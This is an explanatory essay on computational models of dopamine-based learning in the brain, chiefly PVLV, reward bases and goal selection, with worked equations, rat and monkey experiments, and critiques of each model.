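In the simulation, delivering a reward after the unreliable cue causes a burst of about 0.5, and omitting it causes a dip of about 0.5. Activity in the habenula layer changes by a similar amount in the opposite direction. When the researchers stop all rewards, the dips are smaller for the unreliable cue than for the reliable one because the expected reward was smaller.

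The expectation settles at 0.5 because the errors balance there. The connections onto patch cells change according to

Δw = ε f(δ) x max(y, b)

where x is the input, y is the patch cell's activity and b is a signal from the amygdala that allows the cell to learn before it has become active. The dopamine term f(δ) works as it does in the amygdala. If P were 0.3, a reward would cause an error of +0.7 and an omission an error of −0.3. On average the error would be +0.2, so P would rise. At 0.5, the errors are equal and opposite, and P stops changing on average. For a cue that brings a reward a quarter of the time, they balance at 0.25.

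This assumes that a dip produces as much learning as a burst of the same size, which is hard to reconcile with real dopamine cells. They fire about five times a second at rest, so a pause of 200 milliseconds removes about one spike, whereas a burst can add several. *Neural mechanisms of acquired phasic dopamine responses in learning* calls the relative strength of the two signals controversial. If dips produced only half as much learning as bursts, P would settle at two-thirds for a cue rewarded half the time, and the animal would expect too much reward.

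Dopamine firing has little room to fall, but the length of a pause might make up for this, with longer pauses signaling larger disappointments. Habenula cells fire faster at rest, so their firing rate has more room to change in both directions. In Daw, Courville and Touretzky's TD model, dopamine carries only positive errors and a separate system provides the negative ones.

### Pauses caused by a cue

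Dopamine cells can also pause at a cue, before any outcome is due. Tobler, Dickinson and Schultz paired a new cue with one that monkeys already associated with juice, and gave no juice after the pair. When the new cue later appeared alone, dopamine cells paused.

Neither of the routes described so far can cause this pause. Patch cells respond at the time of the outcome, not when the cue appears. The amygdala responds to cues, but in the model only increases in its activity affect the dopamine cells, and these increases cause bursts. Mollick and colleagues know of no direct fibres from the amygdala to the habenula. In their model, the pause therefore comes from the matrix cells of the ventral striatum, which receive the cue directly and can reach the habenula through the pallidum.

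Mollick and colleagues admit that the amygdala would be a more natural choice in their theory, since it is supposed to learn about cues while the striatum handles outcomes. Using matrix cells in the striatum instead blurs this division, but in their theory these cells also gate goals into the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC).

Matrix cells have to learn from an outcome that comes some time after the cue. The model solves this with a tag on each connection:

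tag = x y

Δw = ε f(δ) tag

Suppose a cue comes before a shock. The cue's input x is 1 and a D2 matrix cell has an activity y of 0.4, so the connection gets a tag of 0.4. Two steps later, the shock causes a dopamine dip of −1. For D2 cells, f turns the dip into +1, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the connection grows by 0.04. The tag then clears. After enough trials, the cue strongly activates the D2 cell, which excites the habenula and makes dopamine pause at the cue. D1 matrix cells learn from bursts and have the opposite effect on the habenula.

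The striatal experiments on dopamine timing mentioned earlier give the tags some biological support. There is less evidence for the rest of the route. In 2017, Laurent, Wong and Balleine reported preliminary evidence that learning about a cue that signals no reward depends on the habenula, but this doesn't show that matrix cells drive it.

### Rewards that come early or late

Rewards at unexpected times are a harder test for models than omitted rewards. In the Hollerman and Schultz experiments described earlier, dopamine neurons fired a burst whether juice came early or late, but their firing dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late.

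If the juice is late, the patch cells predict it at two seconds and none comes, so P is 1, R is 0 and dopamine dips. When the juice arrives half a second later, the patch cells no longer predict it, so it causes a dopamine burst.

A simple prediction error wrongly implies that when a reward arrives early, dopamine will dip at the usual reward time. Suppose juice usually comes two seconds after a tone, but this time comes after 1.5 seconds. The patch cells don't cancel the dopamine burst, because they don't predict juice yet. But if their timing signal started at the tone and keeps running, they still predict juice at two seconds. None comes then, so dopamine should dip. TD learning makes the same mistake if it represents time as a series of signals that the tone starts and nothing can stop.

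Real animals seem to stop expecting the juice once they have it. In the 2020 version of PVLV, the tone causes the OFC to hold a representation of the coming juice. This representation changes over time, which signals to the patch cells when the juice is due. The juice's arrival clears the representation because the goal has been achieved. The patch cells then get no signal at two seconds, so P is 0 and dopamine does not dip.

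In the online version, a reward also starts a new timing signal, which O'Reilly and colleagues compare to resetting a stopwatch. They reason that one reward often predicts another. For example, an animal that finds some berries will probably find more nearby.

Other models can explain the early-reward case without an OFC. In 1999, Suri and Schultz let events reset the timing signal in a TD model. Daw, Courville and Touretzky's model uses belief states, so once the juice has come, the animal concludes that the trial is over and stops expecting more. The early-reward results therefore rule out a timing signal that continues regardless of events, but they don't favour PVLV over a TD model that represents the task better.

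Mollick and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish their account from Suri and Schultz's. In PVLV only an outcome resets the clock, whereas in Suri and Schultz's model a new cue can reset it. An experimenter could add a second, less precise cue between the tone and the juice and see whether the animal still expects juice at the time the tone predicted.

PVLV also predicts that if an animal expecting juice gets a raisin early, its dopamine cells should burst for the raisin and still dip when the juice fails to come, because the expectation is specific to juice. If the raisin prevents the dip, the animal has probably concluded that the trial is over, or its internal clock responds to rewards of any kind.

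### Where the clock comes from

All of this depends on patch cells receiving a signal that tracks the time since the tone. In 2007, O'Reilly and colleagues drew this signal as a ramp that starts with the tone, and suggested that the cerebellum provides it. They didn't think the details mattered, because any regular pattern of activity would work equally well in the model.

In the 2020 model, the timing signal also has to be specific to an outcome and stop when that outcome arrives, so Mollick and colleagues moved it to the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). They set the signal by hand rather than simulating an OFC that produces it. Their input layer has a separate group of five units for each pairing of a cue with an outcome, and they turned on one unit for each 100-millisecond step. In the simulation of early juice, they also reset the units when the juice arrived.

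The simulation therefore shows only that the rest of the circuit produces no dip if something clears the expectation after an early reward, not that the brain does clear it. The clock also has part of what the animal is supposed to learn built in, because it has separate groups of units for "tone, then juice" and "tone, then raisins" before any training.

Mollick and colleagues say that the frontal cortex is outside the model, and they cite other models in which it learns to hold such information. The online documentation describes the clock as a more complex version of the row of signals in TD simulations. So PVLV keeps the assumption that Schultz, Dayan and Montague admitted had little support from biology.

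PVLV relies less on an internal clock than TD learning does, because only its patch cells need one. The 2020 model reproduces the recordings with long delays when the researchers weaken the timing input by an amount they choose for each delay, so the simulation doesn't explain why a longer wait makes the clock less reliable.

The model's timing is also too precise. In 2008, Fiorillo, Newsome and Schultz found that rewards a few hundred milliseconds early or late caused much smaller bursts than unexpected rewards. In the simulation, a reward that comes one step late causes a full dip and then a full burst. Mollick and colleagues point out that overlapping timing units would blur the expectation. But under the current equations, a blurred expectation would also excite the habenula before every reward, so the model would need the sharpening that they attribute to the pallidum.

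### Other accounts of timing

In the models of Brown, Bullock and Grossberg (1999) and Tan and Bullock (2008), the striatal cells do the timing. A cue starts a chemical process in each cell, and the process peaks at different times in different cells. Dopamine strengthens the response of the cells that peak when the juice arrives. These models don't require a cortical clock, but they need an additional way to stop the process when the juice comes early, because the cue has already started it.

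Vitay and Hamker proposed in 2014 that the striatum tracks time using rhythms in the cortex. If the tone starts one rhythm at 5 cycles a second and another at 6, they peak together again after exactly one second, so a cell that responds when both peak can mark that moment. Adding more rhythms lets the cell tell one second from two. Mollick and colleagues object that this timing stays extremely precise even over several seconds, whereas the recordings show that real expectations are blurred.

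In Ludvig, Sutton and Kehoe's 2008 model, each stimulus leaves a memory trace, which the brain represents with a series of overlapping signals. The later signals are weaker and more spread out, so the animal predicts the juice less precisely when the wait is longer. Mollick and colleagues say that their idea of the OFC clock is essentially the same, although their simulation uses units that don't overlap.

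Damaging each area would help distinguish these accounts. Damage to the ventral striatum should disrupt timing in all the models that include it, but only PVLV predicts that damage to the OFC would too. Vitay and Hamker's model places the source of timing signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Mollick and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida as evidence against this because interfering with that area did not affect measures of timing. The area did influence dopamine responses when the animals couldn't be sure whether a reward was coming, so it may help them judge which situation they are in rather than keep time.

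A less invasive test would be to give an animal something else to remember while it waits for the juice. If the OFC keeps time by holding the expected juice in working memory, the extra load should make the animal's timing worse, and dopamine cells should burst more for juice that arrives on schedule. If a clock inside the striatum keeps time instead, the load should have less effect, because that clock should be more automatic.

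## Specific outcomes and drives against a single reward value

Juice is worth a lot to a thirsty monkey and very little to one that has just drunk its fill. The dopamine equations of TD learning and the 2007 PVLV model treat the size of the reward as an input, so they don't specify how thirst changes the value of a tone that predicts juice. That effect depends on what the monkey stored when it learned about the tone.

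An animal that has learned that a tone predicts reward might have stored a single number. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, the brain converts each outcome into an amount of reward as soon as it arrives, and V(tone) is the amount to expect after the tone. That number does not identify whether the reward was juice or raisins.

Alternatively, the monkey might store separate expectations of juice and raisins, and multiply each by how much it currently needs that outcome. Psychologists call such a need a drive. The brain would then add the results into one number only at the last step, where its signals reach the dopamine neurons.

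### Weighting outcomes by need

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, put the second idea into equations. They call each type of reward a reward basis and give it a drive, m. The total reward is

r = Σ mᵢrᵢ

where rᵢ is the amount of reward of type i. The animal learns a separate value for each type with an ordinary TD error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now)

When it has to act, it combines the separate values using its drives at that moment:

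V = Σ mᵢVᵢ

The drives do not appear in the learning rule, so a change in hunger or thirst changes V immediately, without any new learning.

Suppose a light predicts one unit of food, a tone predicts one unit of water, and a buzzer predicts soup, which counts as 0.6 units of each. A hungry animal has a drive of 1 for food and 0.2 for water, and a thirsty animal has the reverse.

| Cue | Stored value: food | Stored value: water | Total when hungry | Total when thirsty |
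|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Tone | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Buzzer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A plain TD learner trained while hungry stores only the total values for hunger. When it becomes thirsty, it keeps preferring the light until food has repeatedly turned out to be worth less than before. Millidge and colleagues prove that the two methods agree as long as the drives stay constant, so only an experiment that changes the animal's needs can distinguish them.

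### Where PVLV keeps outcomes apart

The 2020 version of PVLV has separate units for each of its four rewards in both the amygdala and the patch cells of the ventral striatum. The patch cells' timing input from the OFC is also outcome-specific. O'Reilly and colleagues say this distinguishes PVLV from models that treat outcomes as merely good or bad.

In PVLV, the sum that the amygdala's output stage sends towards the dopamine cells does not take the animal's drives into account. Juice therefore counts as much for a monkey that has just drunk as for a thirsty one, unless another part of the circuit corrects for this. PVLV keeps the information needed to adjust to the animal's current needs, but the published equations do not include that adjustment.

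In Rubicon, the frontal cortex reduces outcomes to a number more gradually. According to Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, the OFC represents the specific outcome, and the neighbouring infralimbic cortex represents a more abstract measure of its value. The prelimbic cortex then weighs that value against the cost of the plan.

### Devaluation

Researchers usually test for a specific expectation by making one outcome less attractive after training. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* (Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2016) describes the standard version. Rats learn in separate sessions to press one lever for food pellets and another for a sugar solution. They then get free access to one of the two until they have had enough. Finally, the experimenter presents both levers together for the first time and gives no food for pressing either.

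The rats press more on the lever for the food they have not just eaten. They cannot have learned this during the test, because neither lever produced anything. If the rats had stored only a reward value for each lever, eating pellets would not have changed that value.

Both rewards in this experiment are food, so a single hunger drive would lower the value of both levers. The rats' preference shows that the brain can also lower the value of one particular food. Wassum gives the example of someone who has tacos for lunch and doesn't want them for dinner, but would still enjoy pizza or sushi. A reward-bases model with one dimension for food and one for water could not explain this without a separate dimension for each familiar food. PVLV would have the same problem if its four rewards stood for broad categories such as food and water.

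Mannella and colleagues collected lesion studies showing which areas the effect depends on. Rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala, the taste region of the insular cortex, the core of the nucleus accumbens or the dorsomedial striatum press both levers equally. Damage to the accumbens shell or the hippocampus does not cause this.

Rats with OFC damage still avoid the lever for the devalued food, but they no longer respond less to a Pavlovian cue after the food it predicts is devalued. The Pavlovian result fits PVLV, in which the OFC holds the expected outcome. The lever result seems to count against the OFC having the same role in chosen actions. However, according to Wassum's review, rats need the lateral OFC for the Pavlovian effect but not for the lever effect, and they need the medial OFC for the lever effect.

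A different test shows that rats form both general and specific expectations. They learn that one sound predicts pellets and another predicts sugar water, and separately learn to press a different lever for each. When the pellet sound plays, they favour the pellet lever, although the sound and the pressing were never paired. A general expectation of reward would have encouraged them to press both levers equally. According to Wassum, damage to the basolateral amygdala abolishes this preference, but a food cue still makes rats work harder in general.

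This fits poorly with the 2020 PVLV model. In that model, an animal without a basolateral amygdala should still be able to learn which reward a cue predicts, through the direct route from the cue to the On cells. In rats, the route that survives the damage seems to carry much less detail about the reward. Mannella and colleagues point to a similar result with Pavlovian cues. After damage to the basolateral amygdala, a cue triggers the response even when the food it predicts has lost its value. If the central nucleus is damaged as well, the response disappears.

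### Salt that a rat has never needed

Devaluation lowers the value of something an animal wanted. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested the reverse in rats. One lever signalled a pleasant sugar solution, and another signalled salt water so strong that the rats found it extremely unpleasant. The researchers then induced a state that mimics the brain chemistry of salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. Millidge and colleagues write that the rats immediately approached the lever for salt water.

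A TD learner would keep avoiding that lever until it tasted the salt again and found it better than expected. Separate values for normal and salt-deprived states would not help, because the learner had never been salt-deprived before. In the reward-bases model, only the sign of the salt drive has to change. If the lever has a stored salt value of 1 and the salt drive is −1 in a rat with plenty of salt, the lever is worth −1. If deprivation raises the drive to +1, the lever is worth 1 before the rat tastes the salt again.

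The experiment rules out a single stored number, but other methods could also produce the result. An animal might use a map of what leads to what to predict that the lever leads to salt, then value the salt according to its present state. It might also use a successor representation, which stores how often each situation leads to each other situation and combines this with whatever is currently rewarding. Millidge and colleagues argue that both methods are complex and that researchers usually assign them to the cortex, whereas fruit flies adjust their behaviour to their needs without a cortex. The model that Millidge and colleagues propose performed similarly to successor representations with much less memory.

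Lever pressing does not always adjust so quickly. Wassum describes experiments in which rats learned to press for a food while they were full. If they later ate that food while hungry, without having to press for it, they pressed more the next time they were hungry. The rats had to learn what the food was worth when they were hungry. A model that simply multiplied the stored food value by hunger would predict the increase even without that experience.

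The same is true of eating to fullness. Silencing the basolateral amygdala while rats fill up on a food prevents the later drop in pressing for it, but silencing it afterwards does not. Mannella and colleagues infer from this and related work on the insular cortex that the amygdala updates the food's value during the meal and the insular cortex stores the new value for later. So bodily state may affect behaviour in two ways. Approaching a Pavlovian cue, as the salt-deprived rats did, can reflect a new need at once, while choosing an action may depend on a value the animal has updated by eating.

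### Two flavours with the same value

A variation on blocking can also separate the two positions. If a light already predicts a reward, and the experimenter adds a sound and increases the reward, the rat does learn about the sound, an effect called unblocking. In a more informative version, the experimenter keeps the reward's value the same and changes only its flavour.

If a rat likes chocolate milk and vanilla milk equally, expects chocolate and gets vanilla, a model that learns a single reward value has an error of 1 − 1 = 0. A model that learns a separate value for each flavor has an error of −1 for chocolate and +1 for vanilla. Chang and co-authors reported in 2017 that rats learned about a new cue when the reward changed to an equally valued one, but not when the researchers silenced dopamine neurons in the VTA around the time of the change.

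In 2017, Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory reported that dopamine neurons in rats also respond to an unexpected change in a reward's flavour. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* by Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared this response with the response to unexpected extra drops of the reward. Dopamine neurons briefly fired more in both cases. The orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus contributed to these signals in different ways.

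Brain scans suggest something similar in people. In *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations*, Howard and Kahnt (2018) used food odors as rewards and sometimes replaced an expected odor with a different one of equal value. The midbrain responded to the swap, and its responses to changes of odor and changes of value were correlated. Midbrain activity was also directly related to changes in the reward expectations represented in the OFC. These scans measure blood flow, so they cannot show which midbrain cells produced the responses.

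These results support separate storage, but they also show that the 2020 model merges outcomes too completely at the dopamine cells. The model's dopamine response is R − P, where R and P are totals across outcomes. Delivering vanilla when chocolate is expected therefore gives 1 − 1 = 0, however many separate units the amygdala and striatum have. The model predicts no burst, but the rats' dopamine neurons produced one.

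In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) found that the pattern of activity across a group of dopamine neurons carries information about which outcome the animal had predicted wrongly. A defender of PVLV could call the extra burst a general response to surprise, but such a response would not need to differ between flavours.

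### Dopamine neurons with different preferences

The reward-bases model has a separate error for each type of reward, so it needs dopamine signals that differ between rewards. Millidge and colleagues consider two possible circuits. In one, each dopamine neuron carries the error for a single type of reward and trains its own group of cells in the striatum. In the other, each neuron carries a different mixture of errors, and they show that the striatum could still learn the separate values from these mixtures.

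To test the model, they reanalysed data from the only published experiment they knew of that recorded dopamine neurons while pairing cues with distinct types of reward. Lak and co-authors had trained a monkey to associate five pictures with different amounts of juice or banana. They first let the monkey choose between the pictures to measure how much it valued each reward. Later they recorded dopamine neurons while showing one picture at a time, followed by the reward 1.5 seconds later.

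Some neurons responded most to pictures that predicted juice, others to pictures that predicted banana, and others mainly to overall value. This gradient fits the circuit with mixtures better than the circuit with one reward per neuron. But the data came from 19 neurons in a single monkey, and Millidge and colleagues call the test preliminary. They cite separate evidence that some mammalian dopamine neurons respond more strongly to food and others to water.

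A dopamine system like this would partly preserve the distinctions that PVLV loses in its final sum. Each neuron would still combine several signals into one firing rate, but different neurons would combine them differently, so together they could carry several numbers at once.

### How the Rubicon simulations compute reward

The Rubicon simulations include explicit drives. *BOA = BG, OFC, ACC* (pkg.go.dev, 2025) documents a model in which a simulated rodent looks down the arms of a maze. At the start of each arm, it sees a cue for the outcome at the far end, which might be food or water. The arms can differ in length and in the effort they require, for instance if one goes uphill.

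The network has an input layer for hunger, thirst and other needs. In the model, the hypothalamus and brainstem are the main detectors of these needs, and the insula represents them in the cortex. When the animal consumes an outcome, the reward reflects the outcome's value given the current drive, adjusted for the animal's effort. The dopamine signal then reflects the difference between this reward and the expected one.

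The simplest way to put that description into numbers is to multiply drive by outcome size, then subtract a share for effort. This is an illustration, and the simulation may use a different formula. Suppose effort reduces the reward by 10% in a short arm and 40% in a long arm, and the strong and weak drives are 1 and 0.2 as before.

| Option | Reward when hungry | Reward when thirsty |
|---|---|---|
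| One unit of food, short arm | 1 × 0.9 = 0.90 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| One unit of water, long arm | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.60 |

The thirsty animal should take the long arm, although it is harder. If it expected 0.9 for the water and got 0.6, dopamine would dip by 0.3. The documentation's to-do list includes the note "rew is not discounted properly", so the calculation was unfinished in that version.

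The rats in the salt experiment changed their behaviour before tasting anything, so computing reward from drives at the moment of consumption doesn't by itself explain the result. The drive must also affect the choice of cue. The simulation has a built-in instinct to approach cues that match the current drive, and the cortex learns to take over from it. When the network chooses a cue that does not satisfy the current drive, a dopamine dip should make it less likely to do so again. The documentation doesn't describe a test in which a new need makes a previously unpleasant outcome attractive on the first try.

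Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin's theory, homeostatic reinforcement learning, explains why a drive should change reward at all. The body has a preferred level for each of its needs, and the drive, D, grows as the body moves away from that level. The reward for an outcome is how much it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

In a case with one need, D is the square of the distance from the preferred level. If an animal is four units short of water, drinking one unit reduces the drive from 16 to 9, a reward of 7. If it is one unit short, the same amount reduces the drive from 1 to 0, a reward of 1. If it needs no water, drinking one unit raises the drive from 0 to 1, a reward of −1. Excess water therefore becomes unpleasant without a separate rule for punishment. The simple product above could do this only if a drive could go negative.

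The theory explains where an outcome's value comes from but does not by itself specify what an animal stores about a cue. If a TD learner stored only a single reward value, r, its values would be out of date as soon as its needs changed. Millidge and colleagues took the idea of several bodily needs from homeostatic models and added separate stored values. Without these values, their model could not explain the rats' first approach to the salt lever.

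### Steven Byrnes's objections to the 2020 model

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain generates motivation, admires the 2020 model but thinks a single dopamine signal is not enough for everything the model uses it for. The amygdala controls opposite reactions, such as cringing, which usually accompanies bad events, and relaxing, which usually accompanies good ones. Mollick and colleagues use one dopamine signal to train both kinds of reaction by giving the circuits for each kind different dopamine receptors.

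Byrnes objects that this fixes in advance which reactions are good. His example is salivating in anticipation of salt, which signals something good in a salt-deprived animal but something bad in an animal that has just eaten too much salt, so one set of receptors cannot match both cases.

The model also includes a second group of dopamine cells, which burst in response to punishments. But O'Reilly and colleagues say these cells don't influence learning, so including them doesn't resolve the objection.

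Byrnes's other main objection is that the hypothalamus and brainstem do too little in the model. Signals from the amygdala and striatum determine dopamine fairly directly, although neither area monitors the body's salt level. He would put the hypothalamus and brainstem between these areas and the dopamine signal. The amygdala would signal that salt is probably coming, for instance by triggering salivation, and the hypothalamus would determine whether that is good.

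He applies the same reasoning to the lateral habenula. Mollick and colleagues used the ventral striatum instead of the amygdala because the amygdala has no direct fibres to the habenula. This does not surprise him, because the amygdala could act on the habenula through the hypothalamus and brainstem. He thinks the direct connection from the ventral striatum serves a different purpose, subtracting the predicted reward from the actual one.

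Byrnes reports that Jessica Mollick replied to the first objection by saying that, in the model, information about the body's state can travel from the hypothalamus to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and then to the ventral striatum. He still thought the learning would go wrong, but acknowledged that he might be missing something.

Mollick's route could work for familiar needs. An animal that has often been hungry and often been thirsty could learn which cues lead to reward in each state, just as it learns that extinction applies in one room and not another. But salt deprivation was new to the rats in Robinson and Berridge's experiment, so they had never had a chance to learn the lever's value in that state. Their training had linked the lever to a punishment. Even if Mollick's route carries the new bodily signal to the ventral striatum, that does not explain why the signal would have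 the right effect there the first time.

Multiplying each outcome's evidence by its current drive just before the amygdala's output stage adds it up would fix the first response but not the problem with learning. Suppose a rat with too much salt presses a lever and gets salt as expected. The taste is unpleasant, so dopamine dips. In cells that learn to predict reward, the dip lowers activity and weakens the connection from the lever. The rat would lose a correct prediction because the outcome was unwelcome. If the salt instead trained the cells that predict punishment, the rat would have nothing linking the lever to a reward when it later needed salt.

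Byrnes's first objection therefore identifies a real weakness. To learn which outcome a cue predicts, the amygdala needs a teaching signal that doesn't reverse when the animal's needs change. The reward-bases model has such a signal because it learns each value from the amount of salt, food or water and applies the drives later. Byrnes suggests that different dopamine signals could train different parts of the brain. The experiments with flavours make this more plausible, but they don't show that the amygdala receives the signals it would need.

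The second objection has weaker support. Millidge and colleagues cite an experiment in which stimulating certain neurons in the hypothalamus made animals drink within seconds, even when they had already drunk plenty of water. This shows that the hypothalamus can override the body's actual state, but not that the amygdala's signals must pass through it to reach the dopamine cells. In Mannella and colleagues' model, information about the body travels the other way, from the hypothalamus and brainstem to the amygdala, and the amygdala and insular cortex compute an outcome's current value. An experimenter could separate these accounts by repeating the salt test with the connection from the hypothalamus to the amygdala blocked. If the rats still approached the salt lever, the outcome's value would probably be computed after the amygdala.

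### Grossberg's MOTIVATOR

MOTIVATOR (Matching Objects To Internal VAlues Triggers Option Revaluations) is a model of conditioning from Stephen Grossberg's group that gives bodily needs a central role. Dranias, Grossberg and Bullock (2007) describe it in *Dopaminergic and Non-Dopaminergic Value Systems in Conditioning and Outcome-Specific Revaluation*. In the model, the amygdala and hypothalamus together estimate what an outcome is worth, given how deprived or full the animal is. The amygdala then passes this value to the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC).

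The dopamine part resembles PVLV. The pedunculopontine nucleus excites the dopamine cells, and patch cells in the ventral striatum inhibit them at the time the reward is expected. But the model can also learn about values without dopamine. It reproduced devaluation and the loss of interest in a particular food after eating it, neither of which the 2020 PVLV equations can produce without a drive.

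Byrnes agrees that MOTIVATOR avoids his complaint about PVLV, since its hypothalamus is in the right place to make food attractive to a hungry animal and unattractive to a full one. But he dislikes its use of adaptive resonance theory to connect the hypothalamus to the amygdala. This theory is Grossberg's account of how the brain sorts its inputs into categories by matching them against what it has already learned. Byrnes thinks it suits the cortex, which has to discover categories in a complicated world, but not an amygdala that chooses from a fixed list of reactions such as flinching or salivating.

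He gives the example of a calm animal that has learned that a red light comes before a shock. When the light turns on, the hypothalamus is still signalling that all is well. If the amygdala has to match its category to that signal, it might classify the situation as safe and fail to respond to the light. A useful amygdala would instead change the state of the hypothalamus at once.

Byrnes says he knows this model less well than PVLV and could be wrong about it. The simulations reproduce changes in blood pressure when a conditioned cue appears, so a cue can change the simulated animal's bodily state before the outcome arrives. This suggests that his conclusion is too strong, but it does not settle whether the matching rule would still work when the body's current state strongly contradicts the cue, as in his example.

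## How a goal is selected

A thirsty animal may see water at the top of a steep path and sour fruit close by. To choose between them, it has to consider the climb as well as what water and fruit are worth, and it needs a way to get there. In the models that grew out of PVLV, the animal does this by selecting a goal.

### What counts as a goal

O'Reilly's group uses "goal" to mean a pattern of activity across several frontal areas that links something the animal wants to a way of getting it. In the Rubicon model, the goal of a thirsty rat that has spotted water would have the following parts.

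| Part of the goal | Frontal area | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) | Water |
| Its value now | Infralimbic cortex | High, because the rat is thirsty |
| Cost and uncertainty | Anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) | A long climb, and the water may be gone |
| Overall worth | Prelimbic cortex | Worth the climb |
| The plan | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Approach the blue landmark |

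Earlier versions of the theory had only three parts, and the ACC represented overall worth. Part of the change is in the names, because Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Basal ganglia* matches the rat's prelimbic cortex with a forward part of the ACC in primates. In a monkey, the ACC would therefore still represent both cost and overall worth.

A drive makes some goals more attractive but does not select one. For example, a hungry person can finish writing an email before eating. An animal can get a reward without pursuing a goal, as when a raisin drops in front of a monkey. A habit is a response that a situation triggers directly, regardless of the outcome. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* proposes using emotions to identify goals. People feel satisfied when they achieve a goal, frustrated when they are blocked, and disappointed when they give up, but they don't usually feel frustrated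 about a habit. Frustration is hard to measure in a rat, so experimenters mostly rely on devaluation. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants is acting out of habit.

Recordings from monkeys choosing between two options partly support this division of labor (Hunt et al., 2018). OFC activity reflected which option the monkey was attending to and rose steadily with that option's value, while ACC activity separated good options sharply from bad ones. Activity in both the ACC and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex reflected the planned action. But single cells in all three areas respond to a mixture of factors, and the differences between areas are clear only across large groups of cells.

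Damage to the ACC makes animals less willing to work hard for a large reward, and *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* cites this as evidence that the ACC combines reward and cost. The result fits that older version better than the current one, in which the ACC holds only the cost. If the current version were right, an animal without an ACC should ignore effort and choose the hard option more often. The current version could still explain the result if damage to any part of a goal weakens the whole pattern and demanding plans fail first.

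### Settling on an outcome and a plan

The group's interest in the OFC began with a weakness in its models of the basal ganglia. In 2006, Michael Frank and Eric Claus simulated a basal ganglia network that slowly learned which choice was rewarded more often, but was less sensitive to the size and recency of rewards. They then added an OFC that held recent rewards in working memory and influenced the basal ganglia. The larger network estimated values better and switched faster when the better choice changed. Without its OFC, it made errors like those of patients and animals with OFC damage.

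Wolfgang Pauli, Hazy and O'Reilly added the amygdala in 2012. In their simulation, the amygdala learned cues through gradual changes in its connections, while the OFC kept recent outcomes active. Just after the experimenter swapped the meanings of two cues, the OFC held both the old expectation and the new outcomes. This made its response to the cues ambiguous, which helped the amygdala relearn them. Neither model selected a goal in the sense above, because neither weighed an outcome against what a plan would require.

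*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* describes a network that selects goals. Its simulated rat, Emery, first explored a plus-shaped maze at random. The maze had meat at a red landmark, water at a blue one, sugar at a yellow one and vegetables at a green one. The vegetables tasted bitter 80% of the time, the sugar tasted sour 70% of the time, and the meat was sometimes rotten. Emery then had to choose a goal while it had two needs at once, such as thirst and a lack of vitamins.

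Thirst and a lack of vitamins activate the OFC cells for water and vegetables, and these excite the ACC cells for approaching the blue and green landmarks. The green plan also excites an OFC cell for bitterness, which inhibits the green plan. Activity passes back and forth until the pattern stops changing and Emery settles on water, a process that modelers call constraint satisfaction.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a small difference grows. Each plan receives 0.8 units of excitation from its outcome and loses 0.9 times the activity of the other plan. The vegetable plan also loses 0.4 times its own activity because of the bitterness. On each step, the activity of each plan moves halfway towards the sum of these inputs.

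| Step | Approach water | Approach vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Settled | 0.68 | 0.14 |

Without competition, the two plans would settle at 0.80 and 0.57. Competition more than doubles this gap, so the network comes close to choosing one plan.

Emery had one general plan, to approach a target, and another part of the network specified which target, so it did not need a separate plan for each landmark. The aim was for plans to exist before the animal needs them, because an animal can't weigh the cost of a plan it hasn't invented.

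The simulation does not show how the brain commits to the winning pattern. The researchers wanted the ventral striatum to do this, but in this version a programmed step did it.

### Weighing Go against NoGo

The output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly, which keeps the thalamus quiet. The textbook's page on the basal ganglia explains the two pathways by counting inhibitory connections. Go cells in the striatum inhibit the output cells, which inhibit the thalamus. Two inhibitory steps cancel out, so Go cells release the thalamus. NoGo cells act through one more inhibitory relay, the external part of the globus pallidus, so their three inhibitory steps keep the thalamus quiet. Releasing the thalamus lets through a plan that the cortex has already produced.

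In goal selection, the Go and NoGo cells are the D1 and D2 matrix cells of the ventral striatum. They receive the settled pattern of activity from the frontal areas and learn from dopamine whether similar patterns led to good outcomes.

The basal ganglia could keep one running score for each plan instead of separate evidence for and against it. Anne Collins and Frank's opponent actor learning model (OpAL) shows what the separation adds. As *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* explains, one set of weights, G, promotes an action in proportion to its relative benefit, and another, N, suppresses it in proportion to its relative cost. The tendency to act is

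Act = β_G G − β_N N

where β_G and β_N are the weights on benefits and costs. More dopamine at the time of the choice raises β_G and lowers β_N. In the example below, the weights are 1 and 1, then 1.5 and 0.5, and then 0.5 and 1.5.

| Plan | G | N | Equal weights | Benefits count more | Costs count more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb to the water | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.10 | −0.30 |
| Eat the sour fruit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

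With equal weights, the two plans tie at 0.40. An animal with plenty of dopamine should climb, and one with little should settle for the fruit. An animal that had stored only the score for each plan could not shift its preference this way.

If Go wins, the output cells stop inhibiting the mediodorsal thalamus, which connects to all the frontal areas that represent the goal. The thalamic signal allows cells in the deep layers of those areas to keep exciting themselves, so the whole pattern stays active after the cue is gone.

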